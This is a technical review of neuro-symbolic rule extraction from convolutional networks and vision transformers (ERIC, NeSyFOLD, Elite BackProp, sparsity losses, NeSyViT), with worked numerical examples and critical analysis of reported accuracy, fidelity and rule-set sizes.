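Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, also used ERIC with a single layer. They applied it to a network that classified faces as male or female. The network was 93.0% accurate and the rules were 87.3% accurate, with 91.1% fidelity to the network. No rule had more than three conditions. They also extracted rules from networks that detect fluid around the lungs and COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

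### From feature maps to zeros and ones

Padalkar and colleagues start with a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They train it for another 100 passes through the images of the classes they want to explain, then run every training image through the network and record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, each of the 512 maps is a 14 by 14 grid, so the layer produces 100,352 numbers per image. NeSyFOLD reduces each map to its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, which gives more weight to concentrated responses than ERIC's L1 norm does. Take one map with the value 16 in a single cell and another with the value 1 in each of sixteen cells, with zeros everywhere else. Both have an L1 norm of 16, but their L2 norms are 16 and 4. Townsend and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments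 that the L1 norm gave higher fidelity. Padalkar and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two norms.

The threshold of filter *k* depends on the mean and the standard deviation of its norms over all training images:

```
θ(k) = α · mean(k) + γ · standard deviation(k),   with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.7
```

Suppose there are only four training images and a filter's norms are 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the population standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The threshold is 0.6 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.41, or about 3.39, so the filter's column in the table is 0, 1, 1, 1. With the mean as the threshold, as in ERIC, the column would be 0, 0, 0, 1, because a norm has to exceed the threshold and the two norms of 4 only equal it.

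NeSyFOLD's threshold is below the mean when the standard deviation of a filter's norms is less than 4/7 of their mean, and above it when the standard deviation is greater. A filter with norms of 0, 0, 5 and 11 also has a mean of 4, but its threshold is 5.57, so only the response of 11 counts.

When a filter's norm varies little between images, the low threshold can erase useful information. If a filter's norm is 5 for every bathroom and 6 for every bedroom, it separates the two classes perfectly. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 5.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.65, so the filter is on for every image and no rule can use the difference. ERIC's threshold of 5.5 would have preserved it. Neither formula takes the classes into account, so whether a threshold falls between two classes is partly due to chance.

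### From the table to a classifier

For bathrooms and bedrooms, the finished table has 8,000 rows. The description of NeSyFOLD does not specify whether the last column contains the correct class or, as in ERIC, the class that the network assigned. FOLD-SE-M looks for accurate rules if the column contains the correct class, and for rules that agree with the network if it contains the network's class. The choice matters little when the network is nearly always right but could matter when it makes many mistakes.

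One of the resulting programs, from the workshop paper, distinguishes desert roads, driveways and forest roads. Its first rule, with the exception that belongs to it, is

```
target(X,'forest_road') :- trees2(X), not house4(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- not trees3(X), house3_building1(X).
```

To classify a new image, NeSyFOLD binarises the image's 512 norms with the thresholds from the training images and applies the rules. In Padalkar and colleagues' example image, `trees2` and `trees3` are on and `house4` is off. The exception requires `trees3` to be off, so it does not apply, and NeSyFOLD classifies the image as a forest road.

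The layers after the last convolutional one do not affect the program's answer. In the standard VGG16, these are a pooling layer, which shrinks the feature maps, and three fully connected layers, which hold roughly 124 million of the network's 138 million weights. Filters that do not appear in the program's rules also have no effect on its answer.

Sawant and Krejčí regard the modular structure of convolutional networks as an advantage over transformers for rule extraction. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists NeSyFOLD's reliance on convolutional networks, which transformers now outperform, as a weakness. It also criticizes the labelling step for leaving out the exception predicates, which it says restricts what the system can represent. The missing names make a program harder to read, because readers have to look up what `ab1` stands for, but they do not change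 which images the program can distinguish.

### Results with two to 43 classes

Most of the images in the experiments came from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by the kind of scene they show. Padalkar and colleagues used 5,000 images per class, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They started with bathrooms and bedrooms, then added kitchens, then dining rooms and living rooms, and finally home offices, offices, waiting rooms, conference rooms and hotel rooms. Two other subsets each contain three kinds of road scene.

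They also used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They used about 21,000 of these images for training, 5,000 for validation and 12,600 for testing.

The NeSyFOLD figures below are averages over five runs on ordinarily trained networks. "Original" is the accuracy of the network from which NeSyFOLD extracted the rules, "predicates" is the number of different filters in the program, and "size" is the size of the rule set.

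| Classes | Original | System | Accuracy | Fidelity | Predicates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.97 | ERIC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 11 | 52 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.92 | 0.93 | 16 | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.94 | ERIC | 0.81 | 0.82 | 33 | 118 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.84 | 0.85 | 28 | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.96 | ERIC | 0.90 | not reported | 33 | 127 |
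| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.92 | 0.94 | 16 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.89 | ERIC | 0.75 | not reported | 44 | 176 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 32 | 60 |
| Five kinds of room | 0.85 | ERIC | 0.63 | 0.65 | 57 | 171 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.64 | 0.67 | 56 | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 0.70 | ERIC | 0.36 | 0.39 | 85 | 208 |
| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.42 | 0.46 | 84 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | ERIC | 0.73 | 0.73 | 232 | 626 |
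| | | NeSyFOLD | 0.75 | 0.75 | 206 | 418 |

With two or three classes, NeSyFOLD's rules are 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the original network. With five, ten and 43 classes, they are 21, 28 and 23 points less accurate. On the traffic signs, the network misclassifies 2% of the images and the rules misclassify 25%. For the ten kinds of room, the rules and the network classify more than half of the test images differently, so the rules are a poor guide to what that network does.

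Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to binarisation, which loses more information as more filters have to represent more classes. They also suggest that all systems do badly on the ten rooms because the photographs have few distinct edges, while traffic signs have clear ones. Clear edges may well help, since 75% on 43 classes of sign is better than 42% on ten classes of room, but the gap between network and rules is almost as wide for the signs as for the rooms. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to identify the root cause of this loss in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*.

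The printed programs are shorter than these averages. The workshop paper's program for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens has 13 different filters, a size of 19 and an accuracy of 80%, while the average over five runs for the same classes is 28 filters, a size of 49 and an accuracy of 84%. For the printed program, Padalkar and colleagues set the tail to 1% of the training images, twice FOLD-SE's default, so the algorithm discarded more of the rules for rare cases.

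The workshop paper also describes a way to shorten programs without changing the network. Several filters often respond to similar things, so Padalkar and colleagues grouped filters that produced similar feature maps for the images that activated them most. Each column of the table then stood for a group. The average program size fell from 28 to 11 for bathrooms and bedrooms and from 418 to 320 for traffic signs, and accuracy rose by one point in both cases. However, the labelling step could not yet name groups, so these shorter programs had no readable predicates. Elite BackProp, a training method that ties each class to a few filters, shortened the programs further.

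### How far the comparison with ERIC holds

Padalkar and colleagues could not run ERIC because its code is proprietary. They copied its results from two papers by Townsend and others and kept their own set-up close to the one described there. But Townsend and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on the road scenes, while those used for NeSyFOLD started from ImageNet weights and were more accurate.

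NeSyFOLD's rules are more accurate than ERIC's on the two subsets where the accuracy of both original networks is known, but this may be entirely because NeSyFOLD started with a better network. For desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's rules have an accuracy of 79% and ERIC's have 75%. Their networks had 89% and 83.6%, so NeSyFOLD lost 10 percentage points and ERIC lost 8.6. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, both lost about 4 points.

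The workshop paper's results on a third subset, with desert roads, driveways and streets, favour NeSyFOLD more clearly. Its rules reached 88% accuracy, while ERIC's reached 76%. ERIC's rules were about 17 points less accurate than the network they came from, which reached 93.3%, while NeSyFOLD's lost at most 12 points, since a network's accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Padalkar and colleagues report a mean fidelity of 0.78 for NeSyFOLD and 0.70 for ERIC, but the NeSyFOLD mean covers seven datasets and the ERIC mean only the five for which ERIC's fidelity is known. On those five, NeSyFOLD's mean is 0.73 and ERIC's is 0.70. Some of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the five kinds of room, for example, NeSyFOLD's accuracy is 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and ERIC's is 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The workshop paper also includes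 results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which the conference paper omits. ERIC was slightly more accurate on MNIST, at 0.92 against NeSyFOLD's 0.91.

The difference in size is larger and more consistent. NeSyFOLD's programs are smaller on every dataset, with an average size of 120 against ERIC's 211. They use almost as many filters, 63 on average against 71, but each filter appears about twice rather than three times. Part of this reduction comes from the order of the rules. An ERIC rule is a complete path through a tree and makes sense on its own, whereas a NeSyFOLD rule depends on all the rules above it. Rule-set size does not count this dependence, so it overstates how much easier NeSyFOLD's programs are to understand. For the five kinds of room, NeSyFOLD produced more rules than ERIC, 52 against 36, though each was shorter.

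The result for the ten kinds of room depends on an additional step. For this dataset, Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class with the highest confidence scores from the network, or 400 of the 4,000 training images per class. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that the network had learned poor filters for these classes and that the selection reduced the resulting noise, which raised both accuracy and fidelity.

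The workshop paper mentions no such selection, and its results show the size of the effect. There NeSyFOLD had an accuracy of 0.20 and a fidelity of 0.23 on the ten rooms, well below ERIC's 0.36 and 0.39. The number of predicates varied widely (mean 33, standard deviation 28), so some runs probably produced hardly any rules. The other results that the two papers share are identical, so the selection is probably why accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.42. The selection applied only to learning, and the 0.42 was still measured on the ordinary test images. But the rules come from the photographs on which the network was most confident, so difficult ones, such as a hotel room that could pass for a bedroom, had little influence on them.

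## Why does binarising filters cost accuracy, and can training prevent it?

When NeSyFOLD turns a filter's norm into a 0 or a 1, it discards differences that the rest of the network uses. Ordinary training adjusts the filters together with later layers that multiply activations by weights and add up the results, so a response of 9 counts three times as much as a response of 3. This training does not make a filter's responses fall into low and high clusters with a gap between them for the threshold.

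Suppose a network has one filter for desks and one for sofas, and six training images produce these invented norms:

| Image | Class | Desk norm | Sofa norm | Desk minus sofa | Binarised row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | office | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | office | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | waiting room | 7 | 9 | −2 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | waiting room | 5 | 7 | −2 | 1, 1 |
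| 6 | waiting room | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0, 1 |

A later layer that subtracts the sofa norm from the desk norm classifies all six images correctly. NeSyFOLD's formula gives both filters a threshold of 4.94, so two offices and two waiting rooms end up with the same row. Any program must give those four images the same answer, so it gets at least two of them wrong. Other thresholds would do slightly better, but no pair of thresholds separates all six images. The class depends on which filter responds more strongly, and the row doesn't show this when both filters are on.

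With 512 filters, images of different classes will seldom have identical rows. They may more often differ mainly in filters that have little to do with either class. FOLD-SE-M would then need many conditions to separate a few images, and its tail setting discards rules that cover only a few images. This would explain why programs for many classes are longer and less accurate.

In their 2025 paper on sparse filters, Padalkar and colleagues identify binarisation after training as the root cause of the lost accuracy. NeSyFOLD also discards the location of each response and replaces several trained layers, which could also reduce accuracy. The accuracy gap between the network and the rules reflects all these changes together. Training a simple classifier on the 512 continuous norms would show how much accuracy remains just before binarisation.

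### Similar losses in other systems

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) provides evidence that the strength of an activation carries information in other networks too. It tests relatives of the sparse autoencoder whose features can only be on or off. Inserting these features into the base model increased its prediction error. The average feature became easier to interpret, but this advantage disappeared when features were weighted by how often they were on. The paper's hypothesis is that training moved the information normally held in weak activations into features that were on very often and hard to interpret.

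In some systems, longer rules can recover what thresholding loses. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose units behave like soft versions of "and" and "or". To read such a unit as a rule, earlier methods replaced each of its weights with −6, 0 or 6 after training. One unit in the paper has five conditions with weights of size 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. It switches on when both heavily weighted conditions hold and at least two of the other three do. After the replacement gives every weight size 6, the unit requires all five conditions. This kind of error occurred even when training included a penalty that drew the weights towards −6, 0 and 6.

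Baugh and colleagues reproduce the unit's behaviour exactly by splitting it into three rules, each with a different pair of the lightly weighted conditions. This works because the unit's inputs are already true or false. In the example with desks and sofas, however, binarisation has removed the difference between the classes from the rules' inputs. Adding rules can't restore it, so the filters have to change before binarisation.

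### Elite BackProp

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021) designed *Elite BackProp* to shorten extracted rules, which become needlessly long when many filters respond to the same thing. The method ties each class to a few filters.

During training, the method keeps a running total D(c,j) of filter *j*'s average activation on images of class *c*. The *K* filters with the highest totals form the elite of that class. An image *i* of class *c* then adds a penalty for activity outside the elite:

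```
penalty(i) = Σ_j w(c,j) · A(i,j)

w(c,j) = 0                              if filter j is in the elite of class c
w(c,j) = D(c,j) / D(c, K-th filter)     otherwise
```

Here A(i,j) is the mean absolute activation of filter *j* on the image. The total loss, which training tries to minimise, is

```
total loss = cross-entropy + λ · sum of the penalties
```

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalties.

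Suppose *K* is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for bedrooms. Their weights are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.1. The third filter, which narrowly missed the elite, gets the largest weight and is probably the most likely to duplicate the top two. A filter can belong to the elite of several classes, so a single filter that detects trees can be used for both forest roads and streets.

The penalty makes filters outside the elite less active but sets no target for those inside it. A filter in the elite of two classes can therefore exceed its threshold for both, and binarisation then erases any difference in how strongly it responds to each. Kasioumis and colleagues also point out that larger weights in the next layer could undo the penalty's effect. In preliminary experiments, restricting those weights made no significant difference.

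They tested the method with decision trees that imitate a VGG16 network. For forest roads, highways and streets, fidelity rose from 82% to 90%, and the number of different filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12. The network's own accuracy rose from 87% to 89%. For six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 58% to 73%, but the rules were only 71% accurate, compared with 89% for the network.

In the NeSyFOLD conference paper, Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with Elite BackProp for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They set *K* to 20 for the ten kinds of room and the traffic signs, and to 5 for the other datasets. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for ordinary training, then the figure for Elite BackProp.

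| Classes | Accuracy | Fidelity | Predicates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 28 → 10 | 49 → 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 16 → 6 | 26 → 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 32 → 9 | 60 → 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 56 → 12 | 131 → 30 |
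| Ten kinds of room | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 84 → 36 | 131 → 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.85 | 206 → 58 | 418 → 99 |
| Average | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 63 → 20 | 120 → 36 |

The programs became 70% shorter on average, but accuracy rose only slightly. Two thirds of the average gain came from the traffic sign dataset, where accuracy varied widely across the five runs (the standard deviation was 13 percentage points). On the other six datasets, the average gain was less than one point. The rules were still about 12 points less accurate than the networks.

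### Training filters to be on or off

The 2025 paper adds a target for every filter, which Elite BackProp lacks. Its sparsity loss uses a matrix P with one row for each class and one column for each filter. The entry P(c,k) is 1 if filter *k* should be on for images of class *c*, and 0 if it should be off. Each row has *K* ones. Padalkar and colleagues set *K* to 5 for the datasets with two or three classes and to 20 for the ten rooms and the traffic signs.

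A threshold jumps abruptly from 0 to 1, so it gives training no indication of which way to adjust a norm. The loss replaces this jump with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. For an image *i* of class *c*, the calculation is

```
s(i,k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(norm(i,k) − θ(k))))

sparsity loss(i,k) = −P(c,k) · log s(i,k) − (1 − P(c,k)) · log(1 − s(i,k))

total loss = α · cross-entropy + β · sparsity loss,   with α = 1 and β = 5
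```

where θ(k) is NeSyFOLD's threshold for the filter. The second line is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of the distance between a predicted probability and a target of 0 or 1. The total loss combines its values over all filters and images.

Suppose a filter has a threshold of 5 and a target of 1 for bedrooms. A bedroom image with a norm of 5.5 gives s = 0.62 and a loss of 0.47, while one with a norm of 9 gives s = 0.98 and a loss of 0.02. Both images get a 1 in the table, but training still pushes the lower norm up. If the target for bathrooms is 0, a bathroom image with a norm of 5.5 has a loss of 0.97, and training pushes its norm down. The norms therefore move away from the threshold on both sides, and binarisation discards less information.

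The loss also reduces the number of useful filters. With two classes and a *K* of 5, at most ten of VGG16's 512 filters have a target of 1 for any class. Training pushes the rest below their thresholds on every image, which probably accounts for much of the reduction in program size. With 43 classes and a *K* of 20, the matrix has 860 ones in 512 columns, so many filters have to serve several classes.

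*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes another way to prepare a network for binarisation, which is to insert a function at every node. The function initially leaves activations unchanged, then gradually sharpens into a step with two possible values. The reason for this test is that a full explanation of a feature must account for how strongly it is active or show that the strength doesn't matter. The same reason applies to NeSyFOLD. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, train an added layer to produce nearly binary activations.

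### Five training strategies

Padalkar and colleagues compared five ways of using the sparsity loss, TS1 to TS5. In each, training starts from the same pretrained network as NeSyFOLD and runs for 100 epochs. The figures below are averages over the seven datasets, with five runs on each.

| Strategy | Accuracy of rules | Size | Accuracy of network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp, for comparison | 0.78 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
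| TS1: ordinary training, then sparsity loss | 0.77 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| TS2: strongest filters, sparsity loss from the start | 0.86 | 24 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| TS3: random filters, sparsity loss from the start | 0.87 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| TS4: random filters, no cross-entropy | 0.79 | 14 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| TS5: random filters, no thresholds | 0.61 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

TS1 trains the network for 50 epochs with cross-entropy alone. It then chooses the filters that respond most strongly to each class and adds the sparsity loss for the remaining 50 epochs. This was meant to let the filters specialise before the loss fixed their roles. The resulting rules were no more accurate than those from Elite BackProp.

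TS2 uses the ImageNet weights to choose the strongest filters before any training on the new classes, and applies both losses from the start. Its accuracy was nine points higher than TS1's. Padalkar and colleagues conclude that filters trained with cross-entropy are a poor choice for the sparsity loss. But TS1 also had only half as many epochs with the sparsity loss, so the difference could come from the choice of filters, the length of training with that loss, or both.

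TS3 assigns filters to classes at random, and it produced the most accurate rules on average, so a filter's previous role evidently matters little if training can give it a new one. But the advantage over TS2 is small and inconsistent. TS2 was more accurate on the five rooms (78% against 75%) and the ten rooms (63% against 61%), although its programs were longer.

TS4 is TS3 without the cross-entropy term, so the layers after the filters are not trained to tell the classes apart. The network is no more accurate than guessing: 50% for two classes, 33% for three and 3% for the 43 signs. Yet the rules extracted from its filters are 94% accurate for bathrooms and bedrooms and 90% for the signs. The targets in P depend on each image's class, so the sparsity loss itself trains the filters to separate the classes. This makes the rules' accuracy less surprising, though Padalkar and colleagues call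 it remarkable. They add that the filters respond to relevant objects such as toilets and beds, but filters that only detect classes could support equally accurate rules.

TS4's rules classify well, but with a fidelity of 24% they do not explain the network's answers. Padalkar and colleagues describe the result as a stand-alone model that does not follow the original at all. They recommend TS4 when short programs are the priority, and TS2 or TS3 when fidelity matters.

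TS5 applies the sigmoid to the norm without subtracting a threshold. A norm is never negative, so *s* can't fall below 0.5, even for a filter with a target of 0. The rules still reached 94% accuracy for bathrooms and bedrooms, but only 17% for the signs and 8% for the ten rooms, which is worse than guessing. The programs for the ten rooms had an average size of 1, so they probably left many images without a class.

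### How large is the improvement?

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a 9% improvement in accuracy, rule sets that are 53% smaller, and accuracy within 3% of the original network. These figures are for TS3. The 53% is a relative reduction, from a size of 36 to 17, but the other two figures are differences in percentage points. Rule accuracy rose from 78% to 87%, a relative increase of about 12%, while the original network's accuracy was 90%.

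The average gap of three points conceals large differences between datasets:

| Classes | Network, TS3 | Rules, TS3 | Size, TS3 | Rules, Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.97 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.94 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.96 | 0.97 | 7 | 0.91 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.88 | 0.89 | 18 | 0.78 |
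| Five kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Ten kinds of room | 0.69 | 0.61 | 29 | 0.44 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.95 | 43 | 0.85 |

With two or three classes, the rules are one point more accurate than the network. They are ten points less accurate with five kinds of room and eight points less accurate with ten. The loss from binarisation has nearly vanished for the easy tasks and the signs, but a substantial part remains for the larger sets of rooms.

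Some of the improvement over Elite BackProp may come from other changes in the set-up. The baseline figures match those in the earlier conference paper, where Padalkar and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the 2025 experiments. For the ten rooms, the baseline rules also came from the high-confidence images alone. The comparison does not include a network trained with the new settings but without the sparsity loss, which would isolate the effect of the loss. However, the higher learning rate did not make the networks themselves more accurate, and the 17-point gain on the ten rooms is large.

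### The cost of retraining

Forcing filters to specialise could have made the networks worse. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the loss that controls how selectively units respond to particular classes. Increasing selectivity lowered test accuracy in every model and dataset they tried, including a network similar to VGG16. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than two points. The results were similar when they applied the term only to the last three layers.

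By contrast, the networks trained with TS2 and TS3 are at most one point less accurate than the baseline networks. Padalkar and colleagues changed only how the last convolutional layer responds, in a large pretrained network with far more filters than it needs to distinguish two or three classes. This may be why they avoided the loss that Leavitt and Morcos found, but their result is little evidence that accuracy would hold up on tasks with hundreds of classes.

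Even if accuracy stays the same, the rules now describe a different network. TS3's 87% fidelity measures agreement with the network trained under the sparsity loss. Explaining a classifier already in use requires rules that agree with that classifier, and similar accuracy does not guarantee this. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of images if they misclassify different images.

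TS1 comes closest to explaining an existing classifier, because it keeps ordinary training and thresholds and adds the sparsity loss afterwards. However, it brought almost no benefit, with a fidelity of 79% against 80% for Elite BackProp. The large gains came from TS2 and TS3, which train the filters to suit the rules from the first epoch.

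## How does NeSyViT extract rules from a vision transformer?

NeSyViT adds a layer of 128 new units to a vision transformer, trains them to be almost fully on or off, and passes their values to FOLD-SE-M. Like the sparsity loss for convolutional networks, this training prepares the units for binarisation. Padalkar and Gupta had to create the units because a vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, has none that NeSyFOLD's method could use directly.

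### Why the convolutional method does not carry over

NeSyFOLD needs each filter's feature map because it uses the map's norm to determine whether the filter is on, and the map itself to identify what the filter responds to during labelling.

The last state of the CLS token provides no such map. In the network that Padalkar and Gupta use, it is a list of 768 numbers that don't correspond to positions in the image. It also combines information from the whole image. After twelve layers of attention, even the token for the top left corner may carry information about the rest of the image.

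The classifier uses weighted sums of the 768 numbers, so training does little to make any one of them represent beds. A bed can just as well appear as a small change in hundreds of numbers at once, so putting a threshold on each number may not isolate it. Sawant and Krejčí describe how networks store more features than they have dimensions this way, which makes single units polysemantic. Attention weights don't solve the problem, because they don't show whether the prediction depended on the information.

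Padalkar and Gupta's claim that vision transformers lack explicit concept detectors is probably too strong. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) assigned concepts to individual neurons in vision transformers and found a hierarchy of features, even though attention can reach the whole image from the first layer. It also found that fine-tuning a transformer for a specific task reduced the number of concepts its neurons encoded. NeSyViT fine-tunes its transformer for as few as two classes, so it may lose some concepts that would make good predicates.

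### The concept layer

Padalkar and Gupta start with ViT-Base, a transformer of 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, pretrained on ImageNet. They remove the classification head, the final layer that turns the CLS state into class scores, and put what they call a sparse concept layer in its place. If *h* is the last state of the CLS token, the output of unit *j* is

```
z(j) = sigmoid( w(j) · h + b(j) ),   j = 1, ..., 128
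```

Each unit has its own list of 768 weights, w(j), and a constant, b(j).

A unit counts as on if its output is above 0.5, which happens exactly when w(j) · h + b(j) is positive. Each predicate therefore tests which side of a flat boundary the CLS state lies on. NeSyViT uses the same threshold for every unit and fixes it before training, so training can move the outputs away from it, whereas NeSyFOLD calculates its thresholds from a trained network's activations.

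The layer has 128 units whether there are two classes or 43, and no unit has an assigned meaning when training begins. The training images are labeled with their classes but not with the objects they contain. The word "concept" describes what Padalkar and Gupta hope the units will learn.

### Three loss terms

Padalkar and Gupta use one loss term to give images of the same class similar outputs, another to push all outputs close to 0 or 1, and a third to keep only a few units on for any image.

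The supervised contrastive loss, which Prannay Khosla and colleagues published in 2020, makes images of the same class similar and images of different classes dissimilar. The network processes images in batches of 32. For image *i* in a batch, the loss is

```
L_con(i) = − (1/|P(i)|) · Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]
```

P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same class as *i*, and *a* runs over all other images. Padalkar and Gupta normalise each list of 128 outputs for this term, which usually means scaling it to length 1. The dot product of two lists then measures their similarity, and it equals 1 if they point in the same direction. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much the most similar images dominate the sums.

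In a batch of two bedrooms and two bathrooms, with τ = 0.5, suppose the first bedroom has a similarity of 0.9 to the other bedroom and 0.8 to each bathroom. Its loss is then 0.97. If its similarity to each bathroom falls to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.40.

Sigmoid outputs are never negative, so two images can have a similarity near 0 only if they have almost no active units in common. The loss therefore encourages each class to use its own units. It also discourages differences within a class. Suppose one unit detects beds and another detects lamps. A bedroom with a lamp has the outputs 1 and 1, and a bedroom without one has 1 and 0. Their similarity is only 0.71, and training can raise it by making the second unit respond in the same way to both rooms. Training therefore favors units that detect bedrooms over units that detect an object found in only some bedrooms, which is a serious drawback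 if the rules are supposed to be about objects.

The entropy term pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. For a batch of *N* images it is

```
L_ent = − (1/(N·128)) · Σ_i Σ_j [ z_ij · log z_ij + (1 − z_ij) · log(1 − z_ij) ]
```

apart from a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. An output of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, an output of 0.95 about 0.20 and an output of 0.99 about 0.06. The term pushes an output of 0.6 up and an output of 0.4 down, regardless of the class of the image. The sparsity loss for filters works differently, because it gives each filter a target for each class. In NeSyViT, training determines which units are on for which class.

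The L1 term is the average of all outputs:

```
L_1 = (1/(N·128)) · Σ_i Σ_j |z_ij|
```

The average is 0.016 if two of the 128 units are fully on and the rest are off, and 0.5 if half are on. Padalkar and Gupta took the idea of penalising activity from sparse autoencoders. They expect fewer active units to lead to fewer predicates and shorter programs.

The entropy and L1 terms alone would be lowest if every unit were off for every image, which would make the layer useless. The contrastive term discourages this. If all images had the same outputs, its value for each image in a batch of 32 would be log 31, or 3.43, as long as another image in the batch had the same class.

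Under the contrastive term, two images can also count as clearly different when all their outputs are very small, because rescaling the lists removes their overall size. If two units have outputs of 0.04 and 0.0004 for one image and 0.0004 and 0.04 for another, the similarity of the images is 0.02, yet both units are off for both images after binarisation. No term directly ensures that the classes still differ after binarisation, but the high accuracy of the resulting rules shows that they usually do.

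Training minimises a weighted sum:

```
total loss = α · L_con + β · L_ent + γ · L_1
```

According to the appendix of Padalkar and Gupta's preprint, the contrastive term's weight, α, is 2 for the room and road scenes, and the entropy and L1 terms each have a weight of 1. For the traffic signs, α is 4 and the other weights are 0.001, so the contrastive term has 4,000 times the weight of each of the others. The rules for the signs are still 98% accurate, which suggests that the entropy and L1 terms did little there. Padalkar and Gupta did not test the system with one term removed at a time, so the contribution of each term to the other results is unknown.

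### Which weights change during training

Training almost certainly changes all of the transformer's roughly 86 million weights, as well as the 98,000 or so in the new layer. Padalkar and Gupta write that they trained "the model" for 50 epochs with the combined loss, and they don't mention freezing any weights. Their learning rate for the rooms and roads, 5 × 10⁻⁶, is typical for adjusting a whole pretrained network but would be unusually low for training only a new layer with random initial weights.

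If the transformer is frozen, the new units would combine features that the pretrained network already computes. When all the weights can change, the attention layers also adapt to the new loss, so the rules may rely on features that a transformer trained in the standard way doesn't have. How often the rules and the transformer give the same answer is separate from how accurate each one is.

The combined loss contains no cross-entropy term, and the network no longer has a layer that produces class scores, so it cannot classify an image without the rules.

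### From 128 outputs to a program

After training, Padalkar and Gupta run all the training images through the network and binarise the outputs. This gives a table of 8,000 rows and 128 columns for two classes, and one of 40,000 rows for ten kinds of room. They then run FOLD-SE-M with a ratio of 0.8 and a tail of 0.5%, so with ten kinds of room a rule must cover at least 200 training images.

NeSyViT classifies a new image by binarising its 128 outputs and applying the program as a decision list. A separate step names the units in the rules. It uses the labelling algorithm from NeSyFOLD, but with attention-based heatmaps instead of feature maps.

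### Results with two to 43 classes

Padalkar and Gupta used the same sets of classes as in the NeSyFOLD experiments. For comparison, they fine-tuned a standard ViT-Base with an ordinary classification head on each set. The figures below are averages over five runs, each with a new random split into training and test images. "Predicates" is the number of different units in the program.

| Classes | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Rules | Predicates | Size |
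|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Five kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 44 | 51 |
| Average | 92.86% | 98% | 10.14 | 10.30 | 11.85 |

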